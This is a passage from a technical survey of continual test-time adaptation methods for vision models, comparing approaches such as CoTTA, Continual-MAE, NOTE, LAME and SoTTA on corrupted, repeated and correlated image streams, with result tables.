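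Other methods freeze the source network and train small modules attached to it. EcoTTA, by Song and colleagues, adds a light convolution and a batch-normalisation layer to each block. It minimises entropy on confident predictions, with a penalty that keeps the output of each added module close to the source model's features. It saves memory by not using a teacher.

In *ViDA* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), each original layer gets two side branches. If f is the input to the layer and f_o its ordinary output, the new output is

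f_o + λ_h A_h B_h f + λ_l A_l B_l f

B_h maps the input to a space of, for example, 128 dimensions, and A_h maps it back. B_l and A_l do the same through a single dimension. Liu, Yang and colleagues expected the narrow branch to learn what different conditions have in common, because it has too little capacity to fit each one. The wide branch can fit the current condition closely. This agrees with their measurements on CIFAR-10-C, where features from the narrow branch changed less from one corruption to the next and the wide branch made images of the same class cluster more tightly.

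The factors λ_h and λ_l depend on how much the prediction varies when the system repeatedly switches off random parts of the network. Greater variation gives the wide branch more weight. A teacher model receives an altered copy of each image and supplies the pseudo-labels for training both branches.

*Visual prompts* go further and leave every layer unchanged. VDP, by Gan and colleagues, instead learns small patterns to add to the input image. These patterns make up about 0.1% of the parameters. They are trained with a cross-entropy loss between teacher and student, and a penalty discourages changes to those that mattered under earlier conditions. Maharana and colleagues consider the method very sensitive to the strength of this penalty and doubt that such small patterns can correct a severe shift.

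If the backbone is frozen, an operator can recover the exact source model by removing the modules. This makes forgetting reversible but does not prevent it, because the modules can drift like any other weights, and the adapted model's predictions can become worse than the source model's.

Maharana and colleagues compiled the following results for one pass through CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, all with a WideResNet-28:

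| Method | Part it changes | Needed from the source data, beyond the weights | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTTA | – | Nothing | 16.2 |
| PETAL | Choice of weights to restore | Importance estimates | 15.9 |
| RMT | Loss | A small sample or summary | 13.9 |
| EcoTTA | Added modules | A small sample or summary | 16.8 |
| VDP | Input image | Nothing | 14.0 |

ViDA's listed error of 20.7% comes from a vision transformer, so it does not belong in the ranking. The survey's numbers come from several publications and do not always match the originals. For example, it lists Tent's error on CIFAR-100-C as 34.2%, but Wang, Fink and colleagues measured 60.9%. Small differences between rows are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

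### Repeating the benchmark twenty times

A single pass through the corruptions can't show that a method is safe to leave running. In their July 2026 survey, Maharana and colleagues state that CoTTA and PETAL perform consistently over many rounds because both restore weights. They say RoTTA, which learns from a class-balanced memory of recent images, is similarly stable. They report that Tent's error can exceed 50% after ten rounds of CIFAR-10-C, but their discussion gives no figures for CoTTA or PETAL.

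Sójka and colleagues tested this directly in September 2026 and came to the opposite conclusion. They adapted a ResNet-50 using only CoTTA's consistency loss, without restoration. With a moving-average teacher, the student's accuracy averaged 27.3% over one pass through ImageNet-C but only 7.9% over 20 passes, well below the frozen model's 18.0%. They then set m to 1, so that the teacher kept its source weights throughout, and took the predictions from the student. Accuracy averaged 28.8% over one pass and 31.3% over 20.

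To explain this, they split each student update into the step that true labels would have produced and an error caused by wrong pseudo-labels. A moving-average teacher gradually absorbs these errors, so its pseudo-labels get worse and the student's next errors get larger. A fixed teacher also makes mistakes, but the student's errors can't make them worse. The student can still learn from a fixed teacher because the loss compares predictions for different versions of an image, and making those predictions agree can improve the student's features.

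They also argue that a moving-average teacher loses its tie to the source model because the term mⁿθ₀ tends to zero. This part of the argument is weaker, because every student state θᵢ is the source weights plus the updates so far. If the student never moved, the average would remain exactly θ₀. The risk is that updates accumulate with nothing to pull the weights back toward θ₀. The formula also leaves out restoration, which provides that pull in the full method.

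The experiments with full CoTTA are therefore a better test of the survey's claim. The next table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 20 passes. In DomainNet-126, a classifier trained on photographs has to classify images in other visual styles.

| Dataset | Batch size | Frozen model | Batch statistics | CoTTA | CoTTA with fixed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 64 | 56.5 | 79.1 | 56.0 | 68.3 |
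| ImageNet-C | 64 | 18.0 | 31.4 | 52.8 | 35.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 64 | 36.2 | 39.6 | 50.5 | 39.5 |
| DomainNet-126 | 64 | 54.7 | 54.4 | 45.6 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 56.5 | 75.1 | 23.8 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 18.0 | 26.9 | 3.8 | 27.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 10 | 36.2 | 36.2 | 33.7 | 37.4 |
| DomainNet-126 | 10 | 54.7 | 49.6 | 6.0 | 50.3 |

Full CoTTA did worse than the frozen model in six of the eight rows. On CIFAR-10-C with batches of 64, it had scored 82.2% over a single pass. PETAL's accuracy on the same data fell from 76.6% over one pass to 56.3% over 20. Results were worse with smaller batches, probably because they give noisier statistics and more than six times as many updates for the same images.

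But CoTTA's two successes are large. On ImageNet-C with batches of 64, its accuracy averaged 52.8% over 20 passes, up from 36.8% over one, and keeping the teacher fixed lowered accuracy by 17.4 points. Sójka and colleagues suspect that the original run would eventually have collapsed. They counted the images that the source model classified correctly but the adapted model got wrong. The count kept rising with each pass, whereas it stayed level with a fixed teacher. The rise is a reasonable warning sign, but accuracy had not collapsed when the experiment ended.

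A fixed teacher also adds less than its comparison with the frozen model suggests. In the table, it beats batch statistics alone in five rows, by at most four points, and loses by 10.8 points on CIFAR-10-C with batches of 64. Its 31.3% in the first experiment is about the same as the 31.4% that batch statistics reach without learning. Most of the improvement over the frozen model probably comes from the new statistics, and the fixed teacher mainly keeps the gradient steps from reducing that improvement.

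The fixed teacher helped more in AdaContrast, a method that trains on a contrastive task as well as pseudo-labels. On the repeated ImageNet-C with batches of 64, replacing the moving-average teacher with a fixed one raised accuracy from 18.8% to 40.4%, nine points above the accuracy from recomputing batch statistics. On a ViT-Base, which has no batch statistics to recompute, AdaContrast with a fixed teacher scored 43.5%, compared with 39.8% for the frozen model.

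Most real streams don't repeat the same images 20 times, but CoTTA also fell below the frozen model on a stream of 7.5 million images without repetition. To save time, Sójka and colleagues used one altered copy per image instead of CoTTA's usual 32. With all 32, CoTTA was more accurate on CIFAR-10-C but still collapsed.

They found the same pattern in segmentation. On simulated driving scenes that turned from day to night 20 times, CoTTA at its default learning rate averaged 50.9% mIoU, below the frozen model's 58.4%. Using a fixed teacher raised this to 60.8%. With its usual teacher and a learning rate 100 times lower, CoTTA scored 61.5%. The stability that Wang, Fink and colleagues saw on real driving photographs may therefore depend on their settings, which included a reduced learning rate.

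### Choosing the settings without labels

If restoration worked as intended, a suitable rate should prevent collapse without a fixed teacher. Sójka and colleagues tried six rates on the repeated benchmarks, with batches of 64. These are four of them, with CoTTA's average accuracy in percent:

| Restoration rate r | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.1 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
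| 0.01 | 53.7 | 24.8 | 13.7 |
| 0.001 | 56.0 | 52.8 | 45.6 |
| 0 (no restoration) | 52.7 | 53.5 | 54.5 |

At the default rate of 0.001, restoration helped slightly on CIFAR-10-C and hurt performance on DomainNet-126. Only the highest rate prevented collapse on CIFAR-10-C, but it worsened performance on ImageNet-C by over 24 points. These results contradict the survey's explanation that restoration keeps CoTTA stable.

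Updating the teacher more slowly delays the problem. With m = 0.9999, CoTTA averaged 78.3% over 20 passes of CIFAR-10-C, ten points more than with a fixed teacher, but over 100 passes its accuracy eventually fell below that of the fixed-teacher version. Another compromise is to update the teacher during the first pass and then hold it fixed. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 35.4% to 45.0% but lowered it on DomainNet-126 from 56.0% to 49.1%. The best setting for either approach depends on the length and content of the data stream, which an operator rarely knows in advance.

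The learning rate is just as hard to choose. When Sójka and colleagues used labels to pick the best rate for each of the four repeated datasets, CoTTA averaged 59.5% with its moving-average teacher and 53.1% with a fixed one. When they picked the rate on ImageNet-C and reused it on the other three, CoTTA averaged 40.0% with the moving-average teacher and 46.0% with the fixed one. Batch statistics, which need no learning rate, averaged 51.1%.

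## Masked prediction on video and on changing streams

The masked-autoencoder method for single images resets the network after every prediction. On video this discards useful updates, because the next frame usually shows nearly the same scene. *Test-Time Training on Video Streams* describes a version that keeps the updated weights.

### Carrying the update from frame to frame

The researchers added a branch to Mask2Former, a segmentation network, to reconstruct hidden patches. They trained the network on both tasks jointly, using labelled still images. Joint training had worked poorly for Gandelsman and colleagues, but here the frozen network was about as accurate as one trained for segmentation alone.

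Each video starts from the source weights. For frame t, the system then does the following:

1. It starts from the weights that frame t − 1 left behind.
2. It samples a batch from the current frame and the 15 before it, and hides 80% of the patches in each.
3. It takes one gradient step on the reconstruction error.
4. It segments the complete current frame, using the updated encoder and the unchanged segmentation head.

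With a window of k frames, the objective is

f_t, g_t = arg min_{f,g} (1/k) Σᵢ l_s( g(f(mask(xᵢ))), xᵢ ), for i from t − k + 1 to t

A window of 16 frames covers 1.6 seconds. One step is enough, compared with 20 in the single-image method, because the previous frame's weights are a good starting point.

The tests used KITTI-STEP, which contains urban driving videos, and COCO Videos, which contains three new recordings of about five minutes each, filmed from the viewpoint of a person walking. *Instance segmentation* outlines each object separately, and *panoptic segmentation* also labels the background. The scores in the table are average precision, panoptic quality and mIoU, all out of 100.

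| Method | Instance, COCO Videos | Panoptic, COCO Videos | Semantic, KITTI-STEP test | Seconds per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 16.7 | 13.9 | 52.5 | 1.8 |
| Tent | 16.6 | 14.6 | 52.2 | 2.8 |
| Reconstruction, reset after each frame | 35.4 | 20.1 | 52.5 | 3.8 |
| Window of past frames, but reset | 35.7 | 20.2 | 52.5 | – |
| Weights carried forward, no window | 36.1 | 20.7 | 54.4 | – |
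| Weights carried forward and window | 37.6 | 21.7 | 54.3 | 4.1 |
| Reconstruction on the whole video first | 33.6 | 19.6 | 51.2 | 1.8, plus the training |

On COCO Videos, most of the improvement comes from reconstructing single frames, which more than doubles the instance score even when the weights are reset after each frame. Memory of earlier frames adds only 2.2 points. On the driving videos, single-frame reconstruction does not help, and the gain of just under two points comes from carrying the weights forward. The window raised the score on the KITTI-STEP validation videos from 54.3 to 55.4, but the researchers had chosen its length using those videos, and it did not help on the test videos.

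The large gain on COCO Videos also starts from a very weak baseline. The same frozen network scores 44.9 for instance segmentation on COCO's still images. The sample is small, with only three videos. However, the researchers ran the method on COCO Videos once, with settings chosen on KITTI-STEP, so they did not tune it to these recordings. The method also beat the frozen network on all five quality measures when colourising black-and-white versions of the videos.

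The method takes 4.1 seconds per frame on an A100 processor, 2.3 times as long as the frozen model. The videos run at ten frames per second, so the method is 41 times too slow for live use, though the frozen model is already 18 times too slow. A plain vision transformer saves computation by skipping the hidden patches, but Mask2Former's encoder has to process them as black squares.

### Why recent frames can beat the whole video

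Training on the whole video gives the network every frame, including future ones, and the researchers used the labels to pick the best stopping point for each video. Whole-video training still did worse than the online method on all three tasks, and on COCO Videos it also did worse than training on the current frame alone. The researchers attribute this to *locality*. When the camera is inside a lecture hall, frames from a second ago show the same hall, but frames from before it entered are of little use.

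In Sun and colleagues' online experiments, every photograph had the same corruption, so adapting to one helped the model classify the next. A real video has no single shift like this.

A bound on the error describes the trade-off. Let η be the largest difference between consecutive frames, β the rate at which the segmentation gradient changes with the image, and σ² the variance of the mismatch between the reconstruction and segmentation gradients. If the segmentation loss is strongly convex near its minimum, with constant α, the expected excess loss is at most

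(1/2α) (k²β²η² + σ²/k)

The first term is the bias from outdated frames, which grows with the window. The second is noise, which averaging over more frames reduces. The bound is smallest at

k = (σ² / 2β²η²)^(1/3)

(The published formula leaves out the 2, which makes the window about 26% longer.) If the scene changes twice as fast, the best window shrinks by 37%, for example from 16 frames to 10.

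The derivation assumes that the reconstruction gradient equals the segmentation gradient plus noise that averages to zero. This assumption implies that reconstruction helps, so the derivation explains only how many frames to use.

The method depends on the frames arriving in order. When the researchers shuffled them, its score on the KITTI-STEP validation videos fell below the frozen model's. If a system switches between cameras, its operator would probably need to reset the weights at each switch.

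### Continual-MAE: masking uncertain patches

The standard corruption streams, made of unrelated photographs, have no such smoothness. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Continual-MAE*, brought masked prediction to these streams and added a loss on the class predictions. For each batch, the system works as follows:

1. It runs a small part of the first transformer block ten times with *dropout*, which switches off random units, and measures how much each patch's features vary between runs.
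2. It replaces the 50% of patches that vary most with a learned placeholder.
3. It classifies both the full and the masked image, and penalises the masked prediction ŷ for differing from the full prediction y.
4. It predicts the edge directions in the hidden patches.

The uncertainty of patch j is the standard deviation of its average feature value f over the m = 10 runs:

U(x_j) = √( (1/m) Σᵢ (fᵢ(x_j) − μ)² )

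Liu, Xu and colleagues treat a high value as a sign that the shift has strongly affected the patch. Hiding such patches should leave the encoder with more reliable evidence. The total loss over C classes is

L = −(1/C) Σ_c y_c log ŷ_c + 0.5 ‖P − F‖²

Here F is the *histogram of oriented gradients* (HOG) of the hidden patches, and P is the network's prediction of it. HOG divides the image into cells of 8 × 8 pixels and records the strength of edges in each of nine directions, after evening out local contrast. Dim and bright versions of a photograph have similar histograms, so the shift should affect this target less than it affects pixels.

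Continual-MAE had an error of 12.6% on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, compared with 28.2% for the frozen model, 23.5% for Tent and 24.6% for CoTTA, all with the same ViT-Base network. CoTTA's better-known result of 16.2% is not a fair comparison because it comes from a WideResNet-28, a small convolutional network that most earlier methods also used.

On ImageNet-C, the error fell from 55.8% to 42.5%. Continual-MAE did worse than the frozen model only on fog, with 64.3% error against 57.7%, even though Liu, Xu and colleagues chose HOG partly because it is insensitive to weather. On the real driving photographs from the CoTTA experiments, Continual-MAE averaged 61.8% mIoU over three rounds, 3.2 points more than CoTTA.

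Their ablations, given here as error rates in percent, separate the choice of patches from the edge prediction:

| Patches hidden | Edge prediction | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen model) | No | 28.2 | 55.8 |
| Random | No | 17.1 | 49.4 |
| Most uncertain | No | 14.4 | 47.9 |
| Random | Yes | 15.8 | 47.7 |
| Most uncertain | Yes | 12.6 | 43.6 |

Making predictions consistent under random masks accounts for 11.1 of the 15.6 points gained on CIFAR-10-C and 6.4 of the 12.2 points gained on ImageNet-C. Choosing uncertain patches and predicting edges each add roughly 1.5 to 4 points.

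On ImageNet-C, reconstruction helped only when the target was HOG. The error was 47.9% with no reconstruction, and slightly higher with the other targets: 48.1% with a teacher's features, 48.2% with a simple edge filter, 48.5% with CLIP features and 49.2% with pixels.

However, the decoder started from random weights, as it did in Kojima and colleagues' test of pixel reconstruction. The comparison shows that HOG is easier to use when the decoder has not been trained beforehand, but it provides little evidence about how well pixels would work with a trained decoder.

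Liu, Xu and colleagues also inserted ViDA's side branches into the network, but their ablations do not measure how much these contribute. ViDA alone had an error of 20.7% on CIFAR-10-C with the same network. When the share of hidden patches was reduced from 70% to 30%, the error rose from 14.0% to about 23%.

### Masking without reconstruction

Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, dropped reconstruction. Their method, REM, classifies each image three times, with none, 10% and 20% of its patches hidden. It hides the patches the network attends to most, since these probably show the object. Hiding more of the object should make the prediction less accurate and raise its entropy.

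REM trains each prediction to match those from less heavily masked versions of the image. A second loss preserves the expected order of the entropies:

L_rank = Σ max(0, H(xᵢ) − H(x_j)), where xᵢ is less masked than x_j

If the full image has an entropy of 0.4 and the masked one 0.6, the order is right and the loss is zero. If the values are reversed, the gradient lowers the entropy of the full image. Like Tent, REM changes only the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers, and it needs no teacher. REM took 17 minutes for one run through ImageNet-C, compared with 60 for Continual-MAE and 9 for Tent.

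Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Family Matters*, asked whether the kind of mask matters more than the choice of patches. Their method, M2A, always masks at random and uses REM's consistency loss plus the average entropy of the three predictions. They changed only whether the mask removes one square block, scattered pixels, or a band of *spatial frequencies*. Low frequencies carry an image's broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies carry its edges and texture.

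The next table gives error rates in percent at severity 5, all with a ViT-Base. For the last row, Han and colleagues trained on the true labels at test time.

| Method | What it hides | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Nothing | 28.2 | 35.4 | 55.8 |
| Continual-MAE | Uncertain patches, 50% | 12.6 | 26.4 | 42.5 |
| REM | Most attended patches, up to 20% | 9.4 | 23.4 | 39.2 |
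| M2A, low frequencies | Random low frequencies, up to 20% | 12.3 | 30.7 | 43.4 |
| M2A, block | One random block, up to 20% | 8.9 | 19.8 | 37.4 |
| Training on true labels | – | 6.4 | 16.1 | 35.7 |

Doloriel and colleagues also adapted the network to ten corruptions, froze it, and tested it on the other five. On CIFAR-10-C, the error was 15.6% when blocks were masked during adaptation, 19.8% with low frequencies masked, 41.9% with scattered pixels masked, and 90.0% with high frequencies masked, which is the error rate of random guessing among ten classes. Without adaptation, the error was 25.2%.

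They suggest, as a qualitative explanation, that masking a block leaves the rest of the image intact, while a frequency mask alters every pixel and may remove whatever information the corruption has spared. This fits the failures on blurred images, which have already lost much of their fine detail. It explains less well why high-frequency masks fail on nearly every corruption, although an early failure would also spoil later results because the updates carry forward.

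Over ten passes through ImageNet-C, the error with block masks fell steadily from 37.4% to 33.3%, and REM's fell from 39.2% to 36.9%. The error with low-frequency masks rose from 43.6% to 91.7%. The test was mild for the other methods, since even Tent, which had collapsed on a ResNet-50, reduced its error from 51.2% to 44.2%. The steady improvement with block masks therefore does not guarantee stability on other networks.

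### Reconstruction, masking or the network

REM and M2A achieve low error on these corruptions without reconstruction. Comparing them with Continual-MAE does not isolate the effect of reconstruction, because the methods differ in several other ways. For example, REM and M2A update only the normalisation layers, and on the CIFAR datasets they use a learning rate 100 times higher. Within Continual-MAE, predicting edges reduces the error when the other parts stay fixed.

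The video experiments come closer to a direct comparison. One baseline hides 80% of each frame and trains the network to reproduce its own confident predictions for the full frame. On the KITTI-STEP test videos of driving, this masked self-training scored 54.0, against 54.3 for reconstruction and 52.5 for the frozen model. It achieved most of reconstruction's gain but took 6.6 seconds per frame. The researchers could not run it on COCO Videos, where reconstruction helped far more, because it needs a confidence value for each object, which the network does not give.

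It is also unclear whether masking is better than other ways of altering an image. Continual-MAE's ablation compares random masking against no adaptation, and M2A compares different masks. Neither tests masks against colour changes, noise or crops under the same loss. CoTTA uses such alterations and does much worse on the ViT-Base, but it also has a teacher, restores weights and updates the whole network, so the alterations may not be the cause.

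The evidence on how to choose which patches to mask is mixed. Uncertain patches beat random ones in Continual-MAE, and Han and colleagues avoided collapse on all their datasets only when they masked the object rather than the background or random patches. Yet M2A, which masks a randomly placed block, reached a lower error than either method. The shape of the mask may explain this, since one block hides a whole region while scattered patches leave some of every region visible. Doloriel and colleagues warn that their comparison with REM can't settle the point, because the losses differ as well.

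Every method in the table uses a ViT-Base, so differences between networks cannot explain the ranking, but the ranking does not fully hold on other networks. Han and colleagues also ran REM on a WideResNet-28, choosing which regions to hide either by the strength of the network's activations or by their influence on the prediction. These two versions had errors of 16.9% and 16.5%, no better than CoTTA's 16.2%. (The paper labels these results ImageNet-C, but CoTTA's figure is its error on CIFAR-10-C.) On ImageNet-C with a Swin transformer, REM's error was 46.6% and CoTTA's was 46.8%, whereas REM led by more than 15 points on the ViT-Base. CoTTA had reduced the Swin network's error by 12 points but the ViT-Base's by only one, so its settings for the ViT-Base may have been too cautious. Doloriel and colleagues also found that the kind of mask made little difference on convolutional networks.

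## How correlated, mixed and long test streams make adaptation fail

Most of the experiments described so far use shuffled photographs, so every batch contains a fair mix of classes. On a motorway, however, a car's camera may record 64 consecutive frames that nearly all show other cars. A network that takes its batch-normalisation statistics from such a batch loses much of the evidence that the objects are cars.

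Suppose one channel responds to wheels. Its average value is 5 for cars and 1 for each of nine other classes, with a standard deviation of 1 within every class. In a batch with equal numbers of all ten classes, the channel has mean 1.4 and standard deviation 1.56, so the normalization layer turns a typical car's 5 into 2.3, a strong signal. In a batch of cars alone, the mean is 5, and the same car's value becomes 0. The later layers were trained on balanced batches, where a value near 0 meant a roughly average response to wheels.

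Small batches cause a milder version of this problem even when the images arrive in random order, because a photograph's signal depends on the other images in its batch. If a batch of four contains one car, the layer turns that car's signal of 5 into about 1.5. If it contains two cars, each signal becomes about 0.9.

Adaptation can also fail when a batch mixes different shifts, for example when one server classifies images from many cameras and only some of them are in fog. A channel might have mean 4 and standard deviation 2 in clear weather, with fog turning every value x into 0.5x + 1. A clear value of 6 and its foggy counterpart, 4, should both become 1 after normalisation. If half the batch is foggy, the combined mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 1.66. Normalising with these statistics turns the clear value into 1.5 and the foggy one into 0.3, so neither group is normalised correctly.

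Layer and group normalisation avoid all three problems because they use one image at a time.

### Simulating a correlated stream

The standard test sets have no natural order, so researchers have to create the correlation. In *NOTE*, Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) build the stream from T consecutive slots. For each class, they draw T proportions from a *Dirichlet distribution* and divide the class's images among the slots in those proportions. A concentration parameter δ controls how even the proportions are. One corruption of CIFAR-10-C has 1,000 images per class. With ten slots and a large δ, each slot gets about 100 images of each class, but with a small δ, most of a class's images land in one or two slots. The usual setting is δ = 0.1. ImageNet-C has too few images per class for this procedure, so they sort its images by class instead.

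The experiment compared results on the same images in shuffled and correlated order, using a ResNet-18 and batches of 64. The table gives error rates in percent at severity 5.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10-C, correlated | ImageNet-C, shuffled | ImageNet-C, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 42.3 | 42.3 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| Batch statistics only | 21.6 | 73.4 | 76.0 | 96.9 |
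| Tent | 18.8 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 96.9 |
| CoTTA | 17.8 | 75.5 | 71.5 | 97.0 |
| LAME | 44.1 | 36.2 | 86.3 | 82.7 |
| NOTE | 20.1 | 21.1 | 70.3 | 80.6 |

On CIFAR-10-C, recomputing the batch statistics halved the error when the images were shuffled and raised it by 31 points when they were correlated. Tent and CoTTA also use batch statistics, and their error was only two or three points higher than with batch statistics alone, so nearly all the damage came from the normalisation. On CIFAR-100-C, batch statistics still did slightly better than the frozen model on the correlated stream (65.0% error against 66.6%), probably because even a correlated batch contains quite a few of the 100 classes. Larger batches also reduced the damage, but the system has to wait longer before making a prediction.

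The simulation correlates only the labels, so consecutive images of cars are still unrelated photographs, whereas consecutive video frames are almost identical. That similarity can help some methods. It helped masked reconstruction in the video experiments, where shuffling the frames removed the benefit.

### Normalising each image and balancing the memory

NOTE changes how the network normalises an image and which images it learns from. Its normalisation layer keeps the training statistics unless the image in hand differs from them by more than chance would explain. Let μ̄ and σ̄ be a channel's stored mean and standard deviation, and μ̃ its mean over the L positions of the current image. If those positions were independent draws from the training distribution, μ̃ would vary around μ̄ with a standard deviation of σ̄/√L. The layer therefore allows a tolerance of λ = ασ̄/√L and uses the mean

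μ = μ̄ + ψ(μ̃ − μ̄), where ψ(d) = d − λ if d > λ, d + λ if d < −λ, and 0 otherwise.

With μ̄ = 4, σ̄ = 2, L = 64 and the recommended α = 4, the tolerance is 1. For an image with a channel mean of 4.8, the layer keeps the stored mean of 4, and for one with a channel mean of 7, it uses 6. It corrects the variance in the same way. No other image enters the calculation, so the batch's size and mix don't affect the result.

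For learning, NOTE keeps a memory of 64 images, balanced by predicted class. Once the memory is full, a new image replaces a random image from the most common class in the memory, unless the new image is itself predicted to be in that class. In that case, it may replace an image of the same class, with a probability that falls as the system receives more images of that class. This keeps early and late images equally likely to be in the memory. After every 64 inputs, the system uses the memory to update the stored statistics slightly and to take one step of entropy minimisation on the scale and shift parameters.

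Most of NOTE's improvement on correlated CIFAR-10-C came from the new layer, which reduced the error from 42.3% to 24.6% without any learning at test time. Adding the memory and updates brought the error to 21.1%. But Gong and colleagues had to train their networks with this layer in place, and they fine-tuned the ImageNet network for 30 passes through the labelled training data. An operator who has only a finished classifier can't do that.

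NOTE was also tested on three streams in their natural order. KITTI consists of objects cropped from driving videos, with artificial rain added. HARTH contains readings from body-worn accelerometers, and ExtraSensory contains readings from smartphones. In both, the task is to recognise what the person is doing. The table gives error rates in percent, with standard deviations over three runs for the frozen model and NOTE.

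| Method | KITTI | HARTH | ExtraSensory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 12.3 ± 2.3 | 62.6 ± 8.5 | 50.2 ± 2.2 |
| Batch statistics only | 35.4 | 68.6 | 56.0 |
| Tent | 39.6 | 64.1 | 56.0 |
| LAME | 11.3 | 61.0 | 50.7 |
| NOTE | 10.9 ± 3.6 | 51.0 ± 5.6 | 45.4 ± 2.6 |

Batch statistics and Tent did worse than the frozen model on all three streams, so Dirichlet sampling alone does not explain the failure. NOTE's advantage is larger and more convincing on HARTH than on KITTI, where it is smaller than the variation between runs.

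### Correcting the predictions and leaving the weights alone

A one-class batch can do harm through entropy minimisation as well as through normalisation. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* with two clusters of points, red and green. If the first two batches contain only red points, minimising entropy moves the decision boundary away from them, because predictions become more confident as the distance grows. When green points arrive in the third batch, the boundary has already moved past them, so the model classifies them as red. This can happen even in a network that doesn't use batch statistics. In the SAR experiments of Niu and colleagues, entropy minimisation on images sorted by class left a ResNet with group normalisation less accurate than the frozen model.

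A lower learning rate might prevent this, but the right rate depends on the stream. Boudiaf and colleagues tuned Tent on each of 12 scenarios and then tested each choice of settings on the other 11. In the worst cases, accuracy fell 66 points below the frozen model's.

Their own method, LAME, changes only the predictions. For each batch, it looks for new class probabilities z that stay close to the model's original probabilities q and also agree between images with similar features. Up to a constant factor in the weights, it minimises

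Σᵢ KL(zᵢ ‖ qᵢ) − Σ w_ij zᵢ·z_j

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities for image i are from the original ones. The second sum runs over pairs of images, and w_ij is large when the features of images i and j are similar. At the solution, zᵢ is proportional to qᵢ exp(Σ_j w_ij z_j). If the model gives an image the probabilities (0.45, 0.55), and its two neighbours, each with weight 1, have (0.9, 0.1), LAME changes the image's probabilities to about (0.80, 0.20), which reverses the predicted class.

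LAME's correction works best when neighbours share a class, so correlation helps it. LAME reduced the error on correlated CIFAR-10-C from 42.3% to 36.2%, but raised it to 44.1% on the shuffled version. The correction also depends on the source model being mostly right. In a correlated test from *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (Yuan, Xie and Li, 2023), LAME reduced the error on brightness from 9.3% to 5.4%, but on Gaussian noise, where the frozen model misclassified 72.3% of the images, it raised the error to 73.2%.

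LAME treats every batch separately, so neither improvements nor errors carry over from one batch to the next. According to Boudiaf and colleagues, it takes half the time and memory of methods that update the network, because it computes no gradients.

Class frequencies can also change for longer than one batch, as when a car leaves the motorway for a town. ROID, by Marsden and colleagues, estimates the current mix from the average prediction p̂ over the batch and smooths it. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023), a survey, gives the formula as

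p̄ = (p̂ + γ)/(1 + γN)

where N is the number of classes. ROID then multiplies each prediction by p̄ and rescales the result. Suppose that there are ten classes and the average prediction puts 90% on cars. With γ = 0.1, the correction favours cars over each other class by a factor of nine, and with γ = 1 by less than two. ROID smooths more strongly when the batch looks balanced, so that no class gains an advantage by accident.

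This correction estimates the true class mix from the model's predictions. If fog makes the model mistake lorries for cars, p̂ will overstate the share of cars, and the correction will cause the model to misclassify more lorries. NOTE's balanced memory has a similar weakness because it balances predicted classes rather than true ones.

### Inputs that belong to no known class

A deployed classifier also receives images of things it has no class for, such as a flamingo on the road or a leaf stuck to the lens. It still assigns each one a known class, and most adaptation methods then learn from that prediction.

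Gong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SoTTA*, mixed foreign inputs into CIFAR-10-C and measured accuracy only on the CIFAR-10-C images. The foreign inputs included photographs from CIFAR-100, handwritten digits and random noise. They also included images altered by an attacker, which is a different kind of problem. These inputs lowered Tent's accuracy from 81.0% to 52.1% and CoTTA's from 82.2% to 54.8%. Both were then below the frozen model's 57.7%, which foreign inputs can't affect.

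To find out why, they shuffled 10,000 ordinary images together with 10,000 images of pure noise. As adaptation went on, the model learned to classify the noise confidently, so the gradients from the noise images quickly shrank, while accuracy on the ordinary images fell.

SoTTA is designed to keep foreign inputs out of the update. The source model was usually less confident about them than about ordinary inputs, and its predictions for them tended to fall into a few classes. SoTTA therefore stores an image only if the probability of its predicted class exceeds a threshold, and balances its memory of 64 images by predicted class. Some foreign inputs still get through, so SoTTA also uses a flat-minimum loss like SAR's, which makes the weights less sensitive to a few bad gradients. With this loss, the gradients from noise images stayed large and accuracy on ordinary images rose.

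SoTTA reached 80.0% accuracy with random noise in the stream, 6.4 points more than the best competing method. Without foreign inputs it scored 82.2%, against 82.4% for the best competitor, so its filter barely reduced accuracy.

Random noise is probably an easy case for a confidence threshold. Gong and colleagues found that confidence was higher for foreign photographs than for inputs that looked nothing like the training data. A photograph of an unfamiliar vehicle that resembles a lorry is therefore more likely to enter the memory than one taken through a dust-covered lens. SoTTA also doesn't warn the operator that an input is foreign, because its filter affects only learning, not the output.

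### Correlated classes under changing conditions

NOTE's main tests used one corruption at a time, and the standard continual tests shuffle the classes. Yuan and colleagues combined changing corruptions with correlated classes. Their stream goes through the 15 corruptions in turn at severity 5, with Dirichlet sampling at δ = 0.1, batches of 64 and no resets.

Their method, RoTTA, has three parts:

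- *Slowly changing statistics.* The network starts with its training statistics and moves them 5% towards those of a memory bank at each update. It normalises test images with this running average, so no single batch can distort it much.
- *A balanced and recent memory.* The bank holds 64 images, with equal space for each predicted class. When a class is over-represented, the system prefers to discard images that are old or have uncertain predictions.
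- *A teacher with age weighting.* The student learns from a moving-average teacher, and older images count for less. An image that has just arrived has weight 0.5, one that arrived 64 images ago has 0.27, and one from 192 images ago has 0.05.

RoTTA updates only the scale and shift parameters and, unlike NOTE, works with an ordinary network that is already trained. The table below shows percent error on CIFAR-100-C at selected points in the stream.

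| Method | Motion blur (1st) | Snow (2nd) | Fog (3rd) | Brightness (8th) | Impulse noise (last) | Mean of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 30.8 | 39.5 | 50.3 | 29.5 | 39.4 | 46.4 |
| Batch statistics only | 48.5 | 54.0 | 58.9 | 45.4 | 58.8 | 52.9 |
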